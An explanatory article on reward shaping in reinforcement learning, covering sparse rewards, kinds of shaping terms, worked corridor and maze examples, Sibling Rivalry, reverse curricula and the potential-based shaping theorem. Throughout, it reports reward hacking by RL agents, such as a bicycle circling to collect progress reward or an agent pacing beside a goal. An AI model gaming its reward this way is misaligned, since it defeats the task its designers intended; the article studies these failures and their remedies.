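# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning and how policies exploit it

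## Sparse rewards and the four ways of making them denser

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The natural reward for a task often comes too rarely to learn from. For example, a game might give one point for winning and nothing before that. Designers therefore add rewards for earlier steps that seem to lead towards a win, and train the program on the total. This can make a hopeless learning problem manageable, but the program can also collect the added rewards without winning.

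The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent observes a state (the pieces on a board, the joint angles of a robot), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number. The rule by which it chooses its actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network that takes in a state and puts out a probability for each action. One run from start to finish, such as one game, is an episode. The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

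G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps in the future counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Most tasks involve chance, so researchers compare policies by their expected return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

The base reward, R, is the task's own reward, and a shaping term, F, is any reward that designers add to speed up learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent trains on R + F but is evaluated only on R. Most of the trouble with shaping comes from this difference between the training reward and the evaluation reward.

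### Why sparse reward stalls learning

A reward is sparse if it gives nothing on most steps, and dense if it gives something on most steps. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) define reward density as the share of a task's possible transitions (a state, an action and the next state) that earn more than the usual reward, which is typically zero. A task has sparse rewards when that share is above zero but far below one.

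Suppose a task requires n correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and gives a reward of 1 at the end. An untrained agent acting at random succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is one episode in 1,024 for n = 10, about one in a million for n = 20, and about one in a billion for n = 30. Until the first success, every episode has a return of zero, so the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one action to another. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) explains that without reward the agent cannot update its parameters and keeps acting at random. Even after a success, credit assignment is difficult because the single reward does not show which of the many actions led to it.

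Some agents find rewards faster than one that acts at random. Many algorithms estimate the reward that will follow each action in each state, and the starting values of these estimates strongly affect how long the agent takes to find a goal. Wiewiora (2003) notes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that if the estimates start too low, this time may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, roughly because the agent tries something else whenever an action returns less than expected.

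Shaping addresses the problem by changing the reward. If the same task rewards the agent for every correct choice and ends the episode after a wrong one, an idealised agent that always repeats rewarded choices will fail once per choice on average. That makes about twenty failed episodes instead of a million.

The placement of the extra reward matters, and density alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small environment with 101 transitions, 3 of which led to the goal, then disabled up to four of the unrewarded ones. This raised the density, because the three rewarded transitions made up a larger share of those left. Yet an agent exploring at random reached the goal less often, because the disabled transitions had been useful routes. They also trained teams of agents in a grid world where the agents had to get past laser beams to reach an exit but earned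 no reward for doing so. Adding a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam made the teams learn much faster. Delaying that reward by a few steps led to worse policies, although the density had not changed.

Designers still use sparse rewards mostly because they are hard to get wrong. A designer who can recognise success can write "1 for success, 0 otherwise", whereas every added term is another assumption about how success is achieved.

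### Where the word comes from

The psychologist B. F. Skinner first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to knock a ball down a miniature bowling alley. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, traces the first printed use of the term "shaping" to a 1951 article by Skinner. The trainer rewards successive approximations of the desired behaviour. To teach a dog to hold its head high, for example, the trainer rewards it whenever its head rises above a line on the wall, then chooses a slightly higher line and rewards the dog only when its head rises above the new one.

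Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that "shaping" in reinforcement learning more often refers only to methods that merge the extra signal and the environment's reward into one. Skinner's trainer stops rewarding the dog for reaching the low line once it can reach a higher one, but a classical shaping term stays fixed and keeps rewarding the first approximation long after the agent could do better. Bahrpeyma's review covers many newer methods that change the term during training, but the theory for those is less developed.

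### Four things to pay for

Most shaping terms reward progress, a known attribute of success, resemblance to a reference, or exploration. In the formulas below, s is the state before a step, a is the action, s′ is the state after the step, and w is a weight the designer chooses.

A progress term pays for getting closer to a goal:

F = w · [d(s) − d(s′)]

where d is the distance to the goal. The term is positive when a step brings the agent nearer and negative when it takes the agent away, as in the children's game of "warmer, colder". The distance need not be in metres; it can be the number of subgoals still to reach. The weak point is d itself. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit can shrink all the way into a dead end.

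A known-attribute term pays for a feature that successful behaviour is known to have:

F = w · f(s, a)

where f is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. A parent who gives a child a coin for every hour at the piano is using one, since people who play well have mostly put in the hours. Much depends on whether the term pays once or at every step. A one-time bonus for a milestone cannot pile up, although, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out, it can still change which course of action scores best. A bonus at every step is riskier, because it can make it worthwhile to drag the episode out.

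A trajectory-similarity bonus pays for resembling a reference trajectory, such as a recording of an expert:

F = w · exp(−‖s′ − ŝ‖²)

where ŝ is the state that the reference had reached at the same moment. The bonus equals w for a perfect match and falls towards zero as the two drift apart. A dance pupil who copies the teacher beat by beat is learning from much the same signal. This kind needs more than the others to get started, namely somebody or something that can already do the task, or at least part of it.

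An exploration bonus pays for states that are new, rare or hard to predict. In its simplest form the designer counts visits:

F = w / √N(s′)

where N is the number of times the agent has visited the state, including this one. The first visit pays w and the hundredth pays a tenth of that. A family that gives a child a sticker for trying an unfamiliar food, and a smaller one each time the food comes back, has the same scheme. Where there are too many states to count, researchers train a neural network to predict something about each state and treat its error as a measure of novelty. The formula contains no mention of the goal, which makes the bonus easy to reuse from one task to another. It usually fades as the agent gets to know its surroundings. Even so, Molinghen and Lenaerts warn that exploration bonuses can change the optimal policy just as other shaping terms can.

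The kinds overlap. For example, touching the door handle is both an attribute of everyone who gets through the door and progress towards the other side.

In practice a reward function usually adds several such terms together, each with a weight that somebody has set by hand:

training reward = R + F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + …

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) compares two rewards for tasks like those in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The sparse reward gives 1 for reaching a goal state and 0 otherwise. The dense one, written by people, adds terms for moving the gripper to the object and the object towards its target. It relies on information about the task that the agent does not have, and the agent may learn a worse policy from it than the sparse reward calls for. The weights on the terms determine how much of one the agent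 will give up for another. If the weight on reaching the object is doubled, the agent will give up more of everything else to reach it, whether or not the designer intended that trade.

None of the four kinds guarantees in general that the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that one special form, potential-based shaping, does guarantee this.

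### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means obtaining high reward from the reward function as written while failing at the task its designers meant. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let J be a policy's expected return under the true reward, and J̃ its expected return under a proxy, the reward that the agent actually trains on. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

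J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

That is, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would rather have the two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, because no plan then scores strictly higher than another under the proxy and strictly lower for the owner.

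Even this proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act randomly. Cleaning the attic every day, the bedroom one day in ten and the kitchen never averages 1.1 under both the proxy and the owner's true reward. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen every day averages only 1 under the proxy but 2 under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates every policy the same.

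For shaping, the proxy is R + F, and by this standard nearly any shaping term makes it hackable. Skalse and colleagues call the definition conservative, because it requires only that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite order, whether or not training would ever move from one to the other. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), in which training on hand-written proxy rewards for several environments led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. In some published cases, the true return and the proxy return rise together at first, and then the true return collapses while the proxy return keeps rising, so a designer who plots only the training reward would think the run had succeeded.

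### Three different failures

A policy can learn useless behaviour for different reasons, and the fix depends on the reason. It usually helps to score both the policy's behaviour and the behaviour the designers wanted, first on R and then on R + F.

Suppose a robot arm earns 1 for placing a cup on a shelf, which ends the episode. Its designers add a known-attribute term, w for every step on which the arm is holding the cup. The discount factor is 0.99 and there is no time limit. With w = 0.1, an arm that picks up the cup and never lets go collects 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 in discounted reward, against 1 for placing the cup immediately, so placing the cup is no longer optimal. Wiewiora describes this as the standard danger of arbitrary shaping rewards, in which the learner settles on a policy that is optimal with them but suboptimal for the original task. A better learning algorithm would only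 reach the wrong policy sooner, so the designers have to change the term.

If w is lowered to 0.005, holding the cup for ever is worth 0.5 and placing it is worth 1, so placing it is optimal again. The arm may still never learn to do so. If it is clumsy and a dropped cup rolls out of reach, an attempt at the shelf is worth less than 0.5 whenever its chance of success is below one half. Training then discourages the attempts that would have made the arm more skilful. Learning stops at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a much better one exists. The sign of this is that the observed behaviour scores lower than the intended one even on R + F. Skalse and colleagues note that some well-known examples of reward hacking are of this sort and do not maximise the proxy. More exploration might help, as might practice that starts with the cup already at the shelf.

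In other cases the base reward R is wrong. Devidze repeats an example from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, in which a robot earns reward for collecting rubbish and can earn more by making new rubbish to collect. This unwanted behaviour scores higher on R alone, so there is no shaping term to remove, and a shaping method that provably preserves the optimal policy would preserve this behaviour too.

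## Rewards for progress: the bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known failure of a progress term involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. The agent had to do both at once, because it fell over if it steered straight for the goal without balancing and could end up anywhere if it only balanced.

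Randløv and Alstrøm therefore began with balance alone. The agent restarted after every fall, and they considered the problem solved once the bicycle stayed up for 1,000 simulated seconds. Then they added the goal, with one neural network for balancing and another for steering. They called this progression from an easier problem to a harder one "shaping", in a sense close to Skinner's.

The learning algorithm was Sarsa(λ), which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that will follow action a in state s. After each step it compares the old estimate with what the agent has just found out:

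δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward for the step, and a′ is the action the agent takes next. If δ is positive, the step went better than expected and the algorithm raises the estimate. It also corrects the estimates for earlier steps, by an amount that shrinks by a factor of γλ for each step back in time. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, an action taken ten steps earlier receives about 32% of the correction. To do this, the algorithm keeps a record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace. This matters on a bicycle because the mistake that causes a fall usually happens some time before the fall.

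In the first experiments the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that these circles were "around the starting point", which means the bicycle never came closer than about 950 metres to the goal, though later retellings often place the circles around the goal itself. The agent earned reward during the half of each lap when it was heading roughly towards the goal, and lost nothing during the other half. Riding in a steady circle is also stable, so there was little risk of falling.

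The fix is to penalize the agent for riding away from the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm say their first experiments had no such penalty, which implies that they added one later, and their agent did eventually learn to reach the goal. The cover design of the second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), comes from the paths of Randløv's bicycle.

### Pacing in a corridor

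The same fault appears in a much simpler task. Take a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 10, with the agent in cell 0 and the goal in cell 10. Reaching the goal pays 1 and ends the episode. The designers add 0.1 for every step closer to the goal, and steps back cost nothing. With γ = 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the goal has a return of

0.1 · (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) + 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.96 + 0.91 = 1.87

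An agent that steps forward and back for ever earns 0.1 on every second step:

0.1 · (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03

The best policy walks to cell 9, collecting nine bonuses in a row, and then paces there without ever entering the goal, for a return of about 5.41. From cell 9, a single step into the goal would yield 1.1, while further pacing yields 4.97.

Reducing the bonus helps only if it becomes very small. In this corridor, the agent prefers to enter the goal when the bonus is below about 0.02 per step. That threshold depends on the discount factor and falls to about 0.002 at γ = 0.999. A bonus that was safe in one experiment can therefore become unsafe when somebody changes γ for an unrelated reason.

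A time limit does not remove the problem either. If the episode ends after 40 steps, the best policy walks to cell 9, paces there, and enters the goal on the last step, for a return of about 2.79. The designers would see an agent that always reaches the goal but takes four times as long as it needs to.

A penalty for each step does not necessarily help either. In a teaching example based on the work of Ng and colleagues, a bicycle loses 1 on every step and earns 100 at the goal, with no discounting. Its designers add a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn a total of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can repeat the pair without limit. The penalty prevents this only if it is more than half the bonus.

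Charging for steps back does work. If each one costs 0.1 in the original corridor, pacing earns

0.1 − 0.099 + 0.098 − … = 0.1 / 1.99 ≈ 0.05

against an unchanged 1.87 for walking to the goal. The remaining 0.05 comes from discounting, because each step back happens one step later than the step forward it cancels and so counts for 1% less. Potential-based shaping corrects for this small difference as well.

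Even a signed progress term can reward behavior its designers did not expect. In *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for the robot simulator Isaac Sim, small wheeled robots are trained to drive in a commanded direction. The reward is the robot's forward speed multiplied by how well it is aligned with the command. When the command pointed behind them, the robots learned to drive in reverse, because both factors were then negative and their product was positive. The tutorial notes that this may be desirable. The product measures speed in the commanded direction, and a reversing robot does move in that direction. If the designers also want the robot to face the way it is moving, they have to include that in the reward.

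### Dead ends

Suppose the designers have charged correctly for moving away and that there is no discounting. Over a whole episode, every intermediate distance is then added once and subtracted once, and the progress terms sum to

w · [d(start) − d(end)]

The shaping rewards over a loop add up to zero because their sum depends only on where the agent starts and ends. But this also means that an agent that stops just short of the goal collects nearly as much shaping reward as one that reaches it, even if a wall separates that spot from the goal and makes it a dead end.

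A small grid shows why it might stay there. The agent stands against a wall, with the goal in the next cell on the other side. The nearest gap is four cells up, so the shortest route is four steps up, one across and four down. Distance is the number of grid moves to the goal, ignoring walls, so the agent starts at distance 1. The reward is 0.1 for each step closer, −0.1 for each step away and 1 for reaching the goal, and γ is again 0.99. The detour has a discounted return of about 1.00 and standing still has a return of 0, so the best policy is still to go round.

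The detour is hard to discover. Its first four steps all move the agent away from the goal and lose it a total of 0.39 in reward, and an agent that turns back halfway has lost reward overall. An agent choosing at random among four directions follows the shortest route about once in 262,000 attempts. Until it succeeds, nearly everything it learns about going up discourages it from doing so. With the sparse reward alone, an unfinished detour would carry no penalty, so a distance reward can be worse than no shaping.

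Unlike the corridor's reward, this one makes the right policy optimal, but the agent settles on a poor local optimum, as the clumsy arm did with its cup. The formula for the progress term has the correct sign and size, but straight-line distance is a bad estimate of the remaining work. The distance along open cells would start at 9 and fall by one with every step of the detour. However, the designers would need a map of the maze to compute it, and a good enough map would already contain the solution.

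The same problem occurs with robot arms, even when there is no visible maze. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) describe a simulated arm with seven joints that must slide a ring onto a tight-fitting peg 15 centimetres tall. They explain that if the reward depends on how close the centre of the ring is to the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to put the ring down beside the peg. To do better, it would have to lift the ring over the top, which first moves the ring further from the bottom of the peg.

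Florensa and colleagues also had the arm insert a key into a lock. The key must enter at a particular angle, turn 90 degrees clockwise, move forward, and turn 90 degrees back. The task is complete when three reference points on the key are all within 3 centimetres of their targets. Because the goal was a known position, they thought it natural to add the distance from it as a penalty. The penalty had little effect on the ring task and made performance on the key task considerably worse. Near the lock the arm could learn from the sparse reward anyway, and further away the penalty led it into a local optimum.

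The mild result for the ring seems at odds with the warning about rings left next to pegs. A likely reason is that the penalty was added to the paper's own training method, in which the arm first practises from positions where the ring is almost in place. The arm had therefore already learned to finish the task before it had to start from further away.

### A second distance

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, kept the distance reward and tried to stop agents from settling in its dead ends. They considered tasks in which an episode succeeds if its final state s is within some small distance δ of the goal g. The ordinary distance reward, which they give once, at the end of the episode, is

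1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and −d(s, g) otherwise

An agent cannot collect this by riding in circles, because only the final state counts. The highest possible reward also requires reaching the goal. What remains is the dead end, and Trott and colleagues give the agent a reason to leave it by adding a state to avoid, the anti-goal ḡ:

1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)] otherwise

In a simple task, the designers could mark the dead end as the anti-goal by hand. The method, called Sibling Rivalry, finds it automatically by running two episodes with the same policy, start and goal, and using the final state of each as the anti-goal for the other. Training pulls the policy towards states that score well on distance, so the final state closer to the goal is a reasonable guess at where the policy is about to get stuck.

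If both episodes stop at the same dead end, 2 metres from the goal, the distance between them is zero and each earns −2. If one of them stops 3 metres from the goal and 4 metres from its sibling, the ordinary reward would give it −3, making it the worse of the two. The new reward gives it min[0, −3 + 4] = 0, so moving away from the dead end now earns more than stopping there.

The method also leaves some episodes out of training. It always trains on whichever of the two episodes ended further from the goal. It trains on the closer one only if that episode reached the goal or if the two ended within a chosen distance ε of each other. Excluding the closer episode in other cases stops it from reinforcing the behaviour that led into the dead end.

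The correction disappears by itself as the agent improves. Once the sibling reaches the goal, g and ḡ nearly coincide and the two distances cancel, which brings back the original sparse reward, with about 0 for a failed episode and 1 for a successful one.

Trott and colleagues tested the method in two mazes. In the first, the agent is a moving point. In the second, which is U-shaped, it is a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. They compared the method with the plain distance reward and with two methods that use the sparse reward. One adds a curiosity bonus for surprising outcomes. The other, hindsight experience replay, relabels an episode that missed its goal as a success at reaching the place where it ended. The table shows the number of training runs, out of five, in which the agent found the goal.

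| Method | Point maze | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance reward | 0 | 0 |
| Curiosity bonus | 1 | 2 |
| Hindsight experience replay | 1 | 3 |
| Sibling Rivalry | 5 | 5 |

In the point maze, agents with the plain distance reward consistently learned to go down a corridor at the top that brought them closer to the goal but didn't lead to it. With the ant, hindsight replay found the goal in three runs, but none of them reached a high success rate.

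The next task had no walls. The agent moves around a 13 by 13 grid of pixels, all off at first, and switches pixels on or off until the grid matches a target picture. The distance is the number of wrong pixels. The agent can succeed without ever increasing this distance, so there is no ordinary dead end. Yet agents trained on the plain distance reward made no progress. If the target has 10 of its 169 pixels on, for example, an untrained agent that switches on a pixel at random increases the distance 94% of the time. It quickly learns not to switch pixels, and then it cannot learn which ones to switch.

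Sibling Rivalry solved this task, but hindsight replay also solved it quickly. Sibling Rivalry's advantage in the mazes therefore does not extend to every task where distance is misleading. Trott and colleagues ran the comparisons themselves, on tasks they chose because the plain distance reward fails there.

A larger version of the pixel task was set in the video game Minecraft. The agent saw the world in first person and had 100 steps to build a block structure that matched a target drawn from 4,806 designs. Only an exact match counted as success, and the distance was the number of blocks that differed. With the plain distance reward, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. With Sibling Rivalry, it kept building and learned to match the designs at a high rate. Trott and colleagues could not run a detailed comparison with other methods because of practical limits.

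In the largest U-shaped mazes tested, Sibling Rivalry's success depended strongly on a careful choice of ε. Nearly every point on the way to the goal in these mazes measured as farther from the goal than the dead end did, and the range of ε values that worked shrank as the distance measure became more misleading. The method requires less knowledge of the task than a hand-written correction would, but someone still has to tune ε in the hardest mazes.

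### Starting closer to the goal

Another approach is to leave the reward sparse and change where the agent starts. Florensa and colleagues made this their main proposal and trained their robot arm in reverse. The first episodes begin at or very near the goal, with the key almost fully inserted, so even a clumsy arm sometimes succeeds. The starting positions then move farther from the goal as the arm improves.

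The program finds new starting positions by placing the arm in an old one and making 50 random movements. Every position along the way is a possible new start. Changing the joint angles at random instead would often put the arm inside the lock or the peg. Random movements also give a better idea than distance does of which positions are close to the target. A ring lying beside the peg is a few centimetres from its target, but random movements starting from the target take a long time to bring the ring there.

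The program keeps the starting positions from which the arm succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, since the others are either still too hard or leave the arm little more to learn. It also mixes in some older starting positions so that the arm can still succeed from them.

Without the curriculum, the arm succeeded from about 10% of the test positions in the ring task and 2% in the key task. Even these figures overstate its ability, because the ring was already on the peg in about 14% of the ring positions, and the key was already inside the lock in 22% of the key positions. Agents trained with the reverse curriculum learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts, using the same learning algorithm and sparse reward.

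For this kind of curriculum, the designers need one example of the finished state. They must also be able to place the agent in any state, which is easy in a simulator and much harder with a real robot. Finally, the task must be roughly reversible. Random movements can pull a key out of a lock, but they cannot turn an omelette back into eggs, so the curriculum could not work backwards from an omelette.

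Designers still use progress terms. Some now have a vision model estimate progress from camera images, and reward functions for self-driving cars often include a term for distance covered. Recent work on the bicycle has returned to learning in stages. In 2026 Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues used this approach, called curriculum learning, to train a controller that keeps a bicycle model upright while following a path. The path also gives the controller a nearby target at every moment, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm's agent had only a single point a kilometre away.

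## Potential-based shaping: the theorem that keeps the best policy unchanged

Charging the agent for steps back removed almost all the profit from pacing in the corridor, but discounting still left it with 0.05. Ng and colleagues found a form of shaping that leaves it with nothing. The designers choose a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state, usually an estimate of how promising the state is. For each step from s to s′ they add

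F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that the agent applies to its return. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition never changes which policies are optimal. A policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R, and the reverse holds too. This property is called policy invariance. It holds for any potential, including a bad guess, although a bad guess can make learning slower.

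The formula adds γΦ(s′) to the agent's reward when it arrives in state s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) when it leaves. The subtraction comes one step later, when each unit of reward counts for only γ as much, so the factor of γ on arrival makes the two amounts cancel.

### Why no policy can profit

Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. With discounting, the shaping terms for the first three steps are

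γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first part of each line reappears in the next line with a minus sign. When all the lines are added up, everything cancels except one part of the first line and one part of the last:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and the potential stays within fixed bounds, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero. If the episode ends, designers set the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

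The agent does not choose where it starts, so no policy can alter this total. The cancellation holds in every episode, and therefore also on average when the task involves chance. Shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so their full ranking stays the same.

Ng and colleagues proved the result another way. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. They showed that shaping changes this to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). In a state with potential 0.4, for example, every action is worth 0.4 less than before, so the best action stays the same.

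### The corridor with a potential

In the same corridor, with γ still at 0.99, the potential could be 0.1 times the cell number, except in cell 10, where the episode ends and the potential is 0.

The first step forward now earns 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099, and the ninth earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.091. After discounting, the first nine steps add up to about 0.82. The step into the goal earns 0.99 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 in shaping, which is −0.82 after discounting, so the total is zero.

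Pacing between cells 0 and 1 also yields zero, since a step forward earns 0.099 and the step back loses 0.1, which is discounted to 0.099 because it comes one step later. An agent that walks to cell 9 and paces there collects the same 0.82, then loses about 0.018 on each trip to cell 8 and back. Over unlimited trips, the discounted losses exactly cancel that gain. The table compares these returns with those under the old bonus of 0.1 for each step forward.

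| Policy | Base reward only | Forward bonus | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 0.91 | 1.87 | 0.91 |
| Pace between cells 0 and 1 | 0 | 5.03 | 0 |
| Walk to cell 9 and pace there | 0 | 5.41 | 0 |

Because the starting cell has potential 0, the last column matches the first. A different starting potential would shift all three returns equally.

### Is any other form safe?

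Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designers know nothing about how actions lead from one state to another or about the base reward, only potential-based terms are safe. For any other shaping term there is some task in which it makes a wrong policy optimal. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is harmless too, but it isn't shaping.)

Suppose routes A and B have the same start and end, but a shaping term gives 0.3 more total reward along A. In a task whose base reward is 0.2 higher along B, B is the best route, but an agent trained on the sum of the base and shaping rewards takes A. Potential-based shaping prevents this because it always gives both routes the same total shaping reward.

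The converse still allows other shaping terms to leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks. The one-sided bonus in the corridor was harmless when it was small enough, but the designers needed to know the value of the goal and the discount factor to work out how small. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

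### The potential where an episode ends

Suppose the designers forget the exception for cell 10 and leave its potential at 1. The shaping reward for the last step is then 0.09 instead of −0.9, so the agent keeps the shaping rewards it collected on the way. Reaching the goal therefore earns it an extra 0.99¹⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.90.

A nonzero potential at a final state does no harm in a corridor with one exit, because the agent should go there anyway. With two exits, it can send the agent to the wrong one. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It therefore prefers the first, which has no reward of its own, whenever γ is above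 10/99, or about 0.10. Discount factors used in practice are nearly always higher than that.

Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step. He shows in the 2017 paper that this does not solve the problem, because the potential of the second-to-last state is then left over instead. In the corridor, the agent would keep the 0.82 from its first nine steps. The remedy is to set the final state's potential to zero and still subtract the potential of the state before it on the last step.

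A time limit also creates final states. If the corridor's episodes stop after 40 steps, an agent in cell 8 at that moment keeps 0.99⁴⁰ × 0.8 ≈ 0.54 unless the designers count its last potential as zero. If the reward for reaching the goal were 0.5 instead of 1, this would be more than the 0.46 for walking straight there. Grześ's rule applies only to episodes that stop in cell 8, so the cell's potential can stay at 0.8 in episodes where the agent passes through it.

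### A head start for the estimates

For algorithms that learn estimates Q(s, a), Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as different starting estimates.

He compared two agents that use Q-learning, a relative of the Sarsa algorithm from the bicycle experiment. The first receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but each of its estimates for state s starts out higher by Φ(s). After a step from s to s′ with base reward r, the first agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

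r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where max Q(s′, ·) is the highest estimate for any action in s′. The second agent's estimates are Q + Φ, so its correction is proportional to

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These two expressions are equal, so given the same experience, the agents make identical corrections, and their estimates for state s always differ by exactly Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in the state, so it doesn't affect an agent that chooses by comparing its estimates for the actions. Nearly all the usual methods choose this way, including taking the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one occasionally.

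Shaping with a fixed potential therefore changes how an agent learns but not which policy is best. An agent with a good potential starts with roughly the right estimates, while one with a bad potential starts with wrong estimates and has to correct them. Wiewiora advised designers to skip shaping and set the starting values directly when the agent stores its estimates in a table. Adding a shaping reward is often easier when the agent uses a neural network, because the network's initial estimates are hard to control.

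The equivalence also suggests using V*(s), the return that an optimal policy would obtain from state s, as the potential. Ng and colleagues pointed out that this choice is ideal. In the corridor, V* is 1 in cell 9, 0.99 in cell 8, and so on. With this potential, each step forward has a total reward of exactly zero, including the step into the goal, and each step back has a total reward of about −0.02. The agent can therefore tell a good step from a bad one by its immediate reward. Designers who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice they approximate it.

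Ng and colleagues tested shaping in a grid where the agent lost 1 per step and moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They based the potential on an estimate of the steps remaining, which was the number of moves to the goal divided by 0.8. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. They reported that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time. Neither grid had walls, which could have made the distance to the goal misleading.

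### Potentials that change, and advice turned into potentials

The original theorem assumes that the potential stays the same throughout training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to potentials that change. Their condition is that each state's potential is the one it had when the agent arrived:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time when the agent arrives in s, and t′ is the time when it arrives in s′. Suppose the agent enters cell 4 when its potential is 0.4, and the designers raise the potential to 0.5 before the agent leaves. The shaping reward for leaving must still subtract 0.4. If it subtracted 0.5, the terms would no longer cancel.

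The potential does not have to converge for the best policy to stay unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko tested this result with random potentials that kept changing throughout training. Designers can therefore improve a potential during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* does with a potential from a vision model. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds when the potential changes, because no set of starting estimates can account for later changes.

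People often find it easier to say "moving right is good" than to put a number on every state. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn such advice into a potential automatically. The advice is an ordinary reward A(s, a), such as 1 for moving right or down and 0 for anything else. During training, a second learning process adjusts a potential Φ(s, a), which now depends on the action as well as the state, until

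Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The shaping reward is therefore potential-based and also equal to the advice, so it seems that any reward can be added without changing the best policy.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that Harutyunyan and colleagues' method can change the best policy. When a potential depends on the action, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. The agent can correct for this by adding Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that no correction was necessary if the potential started at zero for every action. But the potential changes as the agent learns it from the advice, so the correction has to use its current value. Without the correction, the agent ends up training on R +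 A, the original reward plus the advice, which is the arbitrary shaping that the method was supposed to make safe.

The original experiments had not revealed this because they used good advice. Behboudian and colleagues repeated two of them, a 20 by 20 grid and a pole balanced on a cart, and also found that good advice made learning faster. They then showed that advice could make the agent settle on a suboptimal policy. Adding the correction restored policy invariance, but good advice no longer sped up learning. Adding Φ back when choosing actions removes much of the advice's intended influence.

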